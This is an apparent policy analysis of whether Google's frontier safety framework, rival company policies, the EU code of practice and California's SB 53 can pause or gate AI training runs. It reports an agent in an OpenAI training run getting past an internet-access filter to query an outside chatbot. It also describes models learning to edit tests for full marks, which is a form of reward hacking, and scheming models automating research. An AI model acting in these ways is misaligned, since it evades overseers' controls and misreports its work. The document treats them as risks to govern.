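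The example probably overstates the loss, because researchers without N would use the previous model rather than work unaided. If that model makes the same half of the work 2.5 times faster, research runs at 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 1.43 times the unaided speed. Two months of research at that speed achieves as much as 1.7 months with N, so the ban would set research back by only about nine days.

A ban also affects researchers more than chips. If N+1 is already in pretraining when the ban begins, the run continues. Suppose the run lasts three months, and researchers meanwhile have to prepare for post-training, which would take them 2.5 months without N. They complete two months' worth of this work during the ban. With N's help, they then finish the remaining half month's worth in 0.3 months. They are ready after 2.3 months, before the run ends, so the ban does not delay N+1.

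If the ban falls before the run, it could delay the start by up to 0.8 months. But Google may have reserved the chips for a particular date and be unwilling to leave them idle. In that case, the run would start on schedule with fewer improvements, making N+1 slightly weaker.

A longer ban has a larger effect. A project that would take six months with N's help would take ten months unaided, or seven with the previous model, if researchers couldn't use N at any point. That is a real delay, but Google would have to go without its own best research tool for most of a year.

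Google may also keep training N itself during the ban, because developing it further doesn't depend on deployment mitigations. After two months of reinforcement learning, N could be noticeably better than the model the safety case describes. A careful reviewer would then ask for a new assessment, and could have to ask again after every update unless Google settled on one checkpoint.

It is unclear whether a ban would cover every way in which N contributes to N+1. For example, developers often use one model to grade another's answers in reinforcement learning. Google could classify this grading, like generating training data, as part of developing N+1 rather than as a deployment of N, even though it would give N considerable influence over N+1.

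### Risks during the run itself

The review before deployment can't prevent harm that occurs earlier. During reinforcement learning, many copies of a model may spend weeks writing and running programs and using tools. The model is then acting on real computers, although Google hasn't released it to employees and so hasn't deployed it under Google's definition.

In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. Sending queries to a chatbot is not catastrophic, but an agent that can reach one outside service might be able to reach others. A safety case written before deployment would have come too late to prevent this incident, because it happened during training.

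Training can also give a model bad habits. Suppose a model is asked to fix a bug but can get full marks by editing the test instead. If it does, training makes it more likely to do so again. thezvi calls vulnerable training environments the easiest way to reinforce misaligned behaviour, and therefore counts protecting them as a matter of alignment as well as control. The habit may be widespread and hard to find by the time Google reviews the finished model.

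Google scans its training environments for weaknesses and monitors what its agents do. Hindustan Times reports that Google wanted stronger safeguards in four areas as it widened access to Argon: hardening the isolated environments in which models run, monitoring for misalignment, and defending against misuse and against prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads). These are sensible priorities, but Google doesn't make starting or continuing a training run depend on them.

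*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, describes how a flaw from one training run could spread. A company might unknowingly use a scheming model to automate its AI research, or even to replace its safety researchers. Google's rule on high-risk internal use covers such deployments, but it depends on reviewers noticing a problem that arose during training, when nobody was required to check for it.

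The security condition covers some dangers during training, including theft of the weights and a model copying itself outside the company. It does little about an agent that damages other systems without copying itself elsewhere, or a flaw that the model learns from its training tasks.

### Argon and the training that continued

Google's restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 is the clearest public case of the company holding back a frontier model for safety reasons. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google gave Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it. Google also volunteered early access to the US government. Koray Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing capabilities at this level safely "requires a phased approach".

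The first users were members of Google's Fairwind programme for trusted cyber defenders. According to The Indian Express, Google wanted to use feedback from early testers to improve the guardrails. After that, it planned to offer the model to paying API users and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan, before a wider release.

Google's own staff did not face a comparable wait. InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also reports that thousands of them were already using the model. The restriction was meant to keep the model away from attackers, and giving employees access did not conflict with that aim.

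Training seems to have continued as well. Google made Argon generally available in October and announced its successor, Carbon, two weeks later. Developers normally need weeks or months to train a frontier model, so Google was almost certainly working on Carbon while it was restricting Argon. Restricting Argon may have helped a great deal against hackers, but it was unlikely to slow the development of more capable models.

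No public report appears to describe Google delaying a training run because of a capability level. This is weak evidence that it has never done so, since a company can postpone a run without announcing it. Google hasn't announced that any model has reached a research level, so as far as the public knows, the security condition for those levels has not applied to any model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

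OpenAI's written rule applies to more of the development process than Google's. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. For AI research, the Critical level is roughly equivalent to Google's automation level, since it concerns models that could fully automate that research.

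OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 was in line with this rule. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI did not confirm the Critical classification until 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026).

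OpenAI also delayed training after its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. For two weeks it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as *Path to Astra* and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describe. An outsider can't tell how much of the delay came from the written rule and how much from the shock of the attack. Either way, the episode shows that a leading developer can stop a large run for a few weeks and start it again when it considers its controls good enough. Such a pause is close to the hold Google described in version 2.0.

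Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching Google's critical level for cyber attacks, and responded by restricting external release. But that level, which concerns help to human attackers, looks closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical one, and at the High level OpenAI also requires safeguards only before deployment. The written frameworks differ mainly at the top of the scale, where OpenAI requires safeguards against a model's risks during development and Google requires only security for the weights.

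Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction by dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. The change came in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers version 2.2 of the policy, so its comparison predates this change.

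Six months later, Anthropic nevertheless paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). So a company can pause without having promised to, and Google might do so even without a rule. But a voluntary pause is easiest when it is short and when competitors have problems too, as they did that summer. A promise would matter most in a close race, which Anthropic has now excluded.

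### The case against stopping a run

Google has a good reason not to make all further development wait for deployment mitigations, because some of these mitigations involve further training. If a model readily helps with dangerous requests, engineers may need to fine-tune it to refuse them, and if it exploits flaws in its tests, they may need to train it on better ones. Freezing the weights until the model was safe would prevent Google from using some of the best methods for making it safe. Google also needs a capable model to test whether its monitors work against one.

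A pause by a single company may achieve little if others are close behind. If rivals neither stop nor speed up, a pause by the leading developer delays the world's most advanced models by the length of the pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose the leader stops for three months and its nearest rival is one month behind. The rival catches up after a month and moves ahead, so the delay is only one month. If the leader had been eight months ahead, the delay would have been the full three months.

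This arithmetic supports Anthropic's decision to make a pause depend on its lead. But that condition makes a pause least likely when several companies are racing, which is when they have the strongest incentive to cut corners. The arithmetic also doesn't apply to every reason for pausing. If a company pauses because its agents are escaping from their training environment, the pause prevents that harm even if a rival is only a week behind.

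Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so a decision to postpone a training run has to rely on a forecast. Forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and a company that postpones several runs for models that turn out to be harmless may stop believing the forecasts. Testing checkpoints during the run reduces this problem, because engineers can stop the run when the model gets close to a critical capability level.

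The direct cost of pausing a training run is easy to exaggerate, because the chips do not have to sit idle. Engineers can save a checkpoint, use the chips to serve customers or run safety experiments, and resume training later from the same point. If a cluster costs $5 million a day, a two-week pause would waste the full $70 million only if the chips went unused. The larger cost is usually the delay in bringing the model to market.

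### The case for stopping one

The simplest argument for delaying a training run is security. If a company isn't ready to protect an automated researcher from theft, it can reduce the risk by waiting to train one. Google accepted this in version 1.0 of the framework, when it aimed to have suitable security before a model reached a critical capability level. Under version 3.1, Google may not learn that it needs better security until the weights are already at risk.

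A reviewer who finds a problem halfway through a training run will also meet much less resistance than one who finds the same problem after it. By the end of the run, the company has spent all the money instead of half, a product launch may be weeks away, and staff have started to rely on the model.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* lists progress too fast for human oversight among its threat models. Better monitoring and security don't do much to prevent this harm, which could occur even if every model behaved well. The obvious remedy is to slow down, but a rule that exempts further development can slow progress only as a side effect of the kind of ban on internal use described above.

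### A narrower gate

The arguments against stopping apply most strongly to a total freeze, but Google could adopt a much narrower rule. After an alert for the automation level, it could continue safety training and testing but pause any training meant to increase the model's research ability until the recommended security was in place. It would have to test checkpoints during the run to know when the rule applied.

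Such a gate wouldn't necessarily delay training. In the earlier example, an alert at 12.5% of the critical level gave Google at least six months' notice. If the security work took five months, engineers would finish it before any model reached the level, and training could go on as planned. If the work took eight months, the run might have to wait up to two months. The people who wanted the model would then have a strong reason to start the security work on the day of the alert, which version 3.1 doesn't require.

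People would disagree about which training counts as safety training and which as capability training. Teaching a model to follow instructions more exactly makes it both safer and more useful, and a team under pressure could describe much of its work as safety training. Google could reduce these disagreements by measuring the model's research ability before and after each round of training, and counting any round that raised it materially as capability training, whatever its purpose. Some disputes would remain over what counts as a material gain, but Google already has to make that judgment to decide when to reassess a model.

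This kind of gate would address theft, and some of the risks that arise during a training run if Google also required secure training environments. It would not limit the pace of progress, because Google could train models as fast as it liked once its security was good enough. If Google slowed down alone, it could delay the frontier by no more than its lead, which may be very short because several developers release models within weeks of each other. A longer delay would require a limit that also applied to Google's competitors.

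## Laws and codes that reach development

A law can set such a limit, because it binds Google's competitors too. The European Union comes closest with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google has signed. Under the code, a company may continue developing a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. California's SB 53 requires Google to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes Google's own rules enforceable but leaves their exceptions in place. Under either system, a regulator would probably learn of a problem only after the training run had ended.

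### The EU code and continued development

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Google announced that it would sign the code in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, and the European Commission lists it as a signatory in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

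The code is voluntary and creates no binding obligations, as the law firm Paul Weiss points out. But the Act's duties bind Google, and the European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. A signatory that departed from the code would need another way to show that it complied with the Act.

Under the chapter on safety and security (English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), a signatory may develop a model further, put it on the market or use it only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or are foreseeably about to become so, the company must reduce them before proceeding. The listed steps are keeping the model off the market or restricting it, adding safeguards, and repeating the assessment. Pausing a training run is not listed, but a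 company that kept training a model after finding its risks unacceptable would still break its commitment.

The code is stricter here than version 3.1 of Google's framework, which exempts further development from the condition on deployment mitigations. The code counts fine-tuning a model to behave more safely as a mitigation, so Google could continue that work while holding back other development.

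Training carries risks even when nobody is using the model, because its weights could be stolen and agents can act on real computers during reinforcement learning. Google might argue that an unused model poses little risk while it trains, which is a fair point about misuse by customers but doesn't cover these other risks.

Google also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within limits. For each main risk, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin for weak tests, failing safeguards and later gains in ability. Loss of control is one of these risks, and it can arise from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models". The automation level could serve as a tier for this risk. The acceleration level fits badly because it uses the word "substantially" instead of a measurable threshold.

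A signatory's framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached. Such a forecast would help Google start multi-year security work long before an alert. Version 3.1 contains no forecast, but Google may have supplied one privately, because the code allows companies to publish a summary and give the full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

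### Tests and security during training

Under the code, companies assess risk continuously throughout a model's life, including development before release. They run light tests at "trigger points", which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development or number of users. A worrying result leads to a deeper assessment, and companies carry out a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

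The company chooses the trigger points but must justify them. A test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, as in version 1.0 of Google's framework, would fit this rule well. Version 3.1's check at the end of a post-training run is also a trigger point, but it comes too late to affect that run. The AI Office could reasonably ask Google why it had no earlier trigger point.

The code requires a company to protect its models against insiders and against outside groups of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It sets no numbered security level, but these attackers almost exactly match RAND's third class, so the minimum is close to security level 3. The company must also consider any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. For a model that could replace Google's research teams, those would surely include states, which points to level 4 or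 higher.

The code describes measures more concretely than Google's framework does. Its measures include a register of every copy of the weights, a check at least every six months on who has access, and isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. A company may use different measures if they achieve the same objectives.

Google's framework allows lower security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. The code's exemption is much narrower. It covers only models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so a rival's poor protection of its own model would not exempt Google from the code's security commitment.

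### Use inside the company

The code's glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, so the rule on proceeding applies to Google's researchers as well as its customers. Google must also tell the AI Office how it has used a model "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", and how it plans to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months.

Google has to answer them only in its Model Report, which is due when the model goes on the market. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). A company that kept its best research model in-house for longer would delay the report accordingly.

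It is also unsettled whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo finds arguments for coverage in the Act's scope provisions, which mention putting systems into service and using their output in the EU. But the Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and it also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A laboratory could try to claim either exemption for automated AI research.

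The code can't settle this, because it doesn't extend the Act's obligations. The Commission's position is therefore strongest when Google is training a new version of a model it already sells in Europe, and weakest when the model is new and Google has never released it, though that may be the kind that matters most for AI research.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €400 billion, that would be €12 billion.

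An investigation normally starts with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, while Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies two, neither of which is Google.

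Stan does not list a power to stop a training run. The Commission would have to rely on the threat of a fine or of losing the European market, which is serious for Google but slow. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine and let several investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A penalty could therefore come many model generations after the training run that caused it.

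Staffing may be another constraint. When the code came out, the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few of them. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### California's duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A model could therefore come under the law partway through post-training.

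California law requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The duty to implement it makes a developer's promises legally binding. The framework must cover how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, so California addresses internal use more explicitly than the EU's AI Act does.

But the law leaves most of the framework's content to the company. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. If Google's framework exempts further development from a condition, Google can use that exemption and still be following its framework. Google can also rewrite the framework, as it has done three times. Any weaknesses in a framework also weaken the duty to follow it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*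 (2026) criticizes companies' frameworks for having "weak teeth" and sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

The law also requires developers to publish a report before they make a new frontier model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also send risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These assessments are more useful than the pre-release reports for overseeing AI research because they don't depend on a release.

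California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. That would pay for less than five hours of computing on the training cluster in the earlier example, which costs $5 million a day. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit would hurt the company in other ways, but the fine alone would be unlikely to persuade it to delay a run.

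Google doesn't appear to have published a separate document for its legal commitments, according to frontierrisk, who tentatively welcomes this. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go further. OpenAI has also published a separate document. Keeping legal and voluntary commitments together has the advantage that version 3.1 probably has legal force in California, but it also gives Google's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will" in every later version.

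### A model that reaches the automation level in March

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 Google tests a checkpoint during post-training and finds that it has reached the automation level. Google's security is at level 3. The run is due to end on 31 March, and Google plans to release the new model on 1 June.

| Rule | What Google must do | Who could enforce it | When they would routinely learn of the finding |
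|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework alone | Reach level 4 or judge its present security adequate | Google's own managers | At once |
| The EU code | Continue training only if it finds the risks acceptable | The European Commission | 1 June, with the Model Report |
| SB 53 | Follow its framework, including the exceptions | California's attorney general | Up to three months later, through the risk assessments |

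Under the EU code, Google has to decide in March whether the risks are acceptable. If its criteria call for level 4 at this tier, it must hold back the training or show that level 3 is enough for now. A Google safety reviewer could cite this commitment in an argument with the project's head. The AI Office would first see Google's reasoning on 1 June, two months after the run ended. Google could take until 22 June to deliver the complete report if the office believed Google was acting in good faith.

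The AI Office would hear sooner about a new version of a model already on the market. Because further post-training had materially changed the model's abilities, Google would have to update the existing report within a "reasonable" time and share the update within five business days of approving it. If the update took four weeks, it would reach the office in early April, still after the run.

In California, the attorney general could not insist on level 4, because Google's framework only recommends it. But without level 4, Google would need to have judged that its security was adequate. If it had continued training without making that judgment, it would have failed to implement its framework. This requirement is a modest gain, since a court can establish more easily whether Google made a judgment than whether the judgment was sound.

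SB 53 would have more force if, on 5 March, Google's researchers started using the checkpoint to automate their work. The framework requires a safety case and approval before such use, and it makes no exception for urgency. If Google went ahead without them, it would be breaking a rule that California can enforce. Even then, if Google had sent its last quarterly assessment on 28 February, the next would not be due until the end of May.

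New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also apply by then. Like California's law, it relies on published frameworks and reports, so it would give New York a reason to ask questions too but would probably not stop the run.

An employee could tell a regulator much earlier. SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, and the burden of proof shifts to the developer once they make an initial showing, according to Steptoe. That protection is important, but regulators shouldn't have to depend on employees risking their careers.

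A short deadline for notifying regulators would help more than a larger fine. The EU code already gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. If the same deadline applied when a model reached the automation level, the AI Office would know by 6 March, with more than three weeks of training left.
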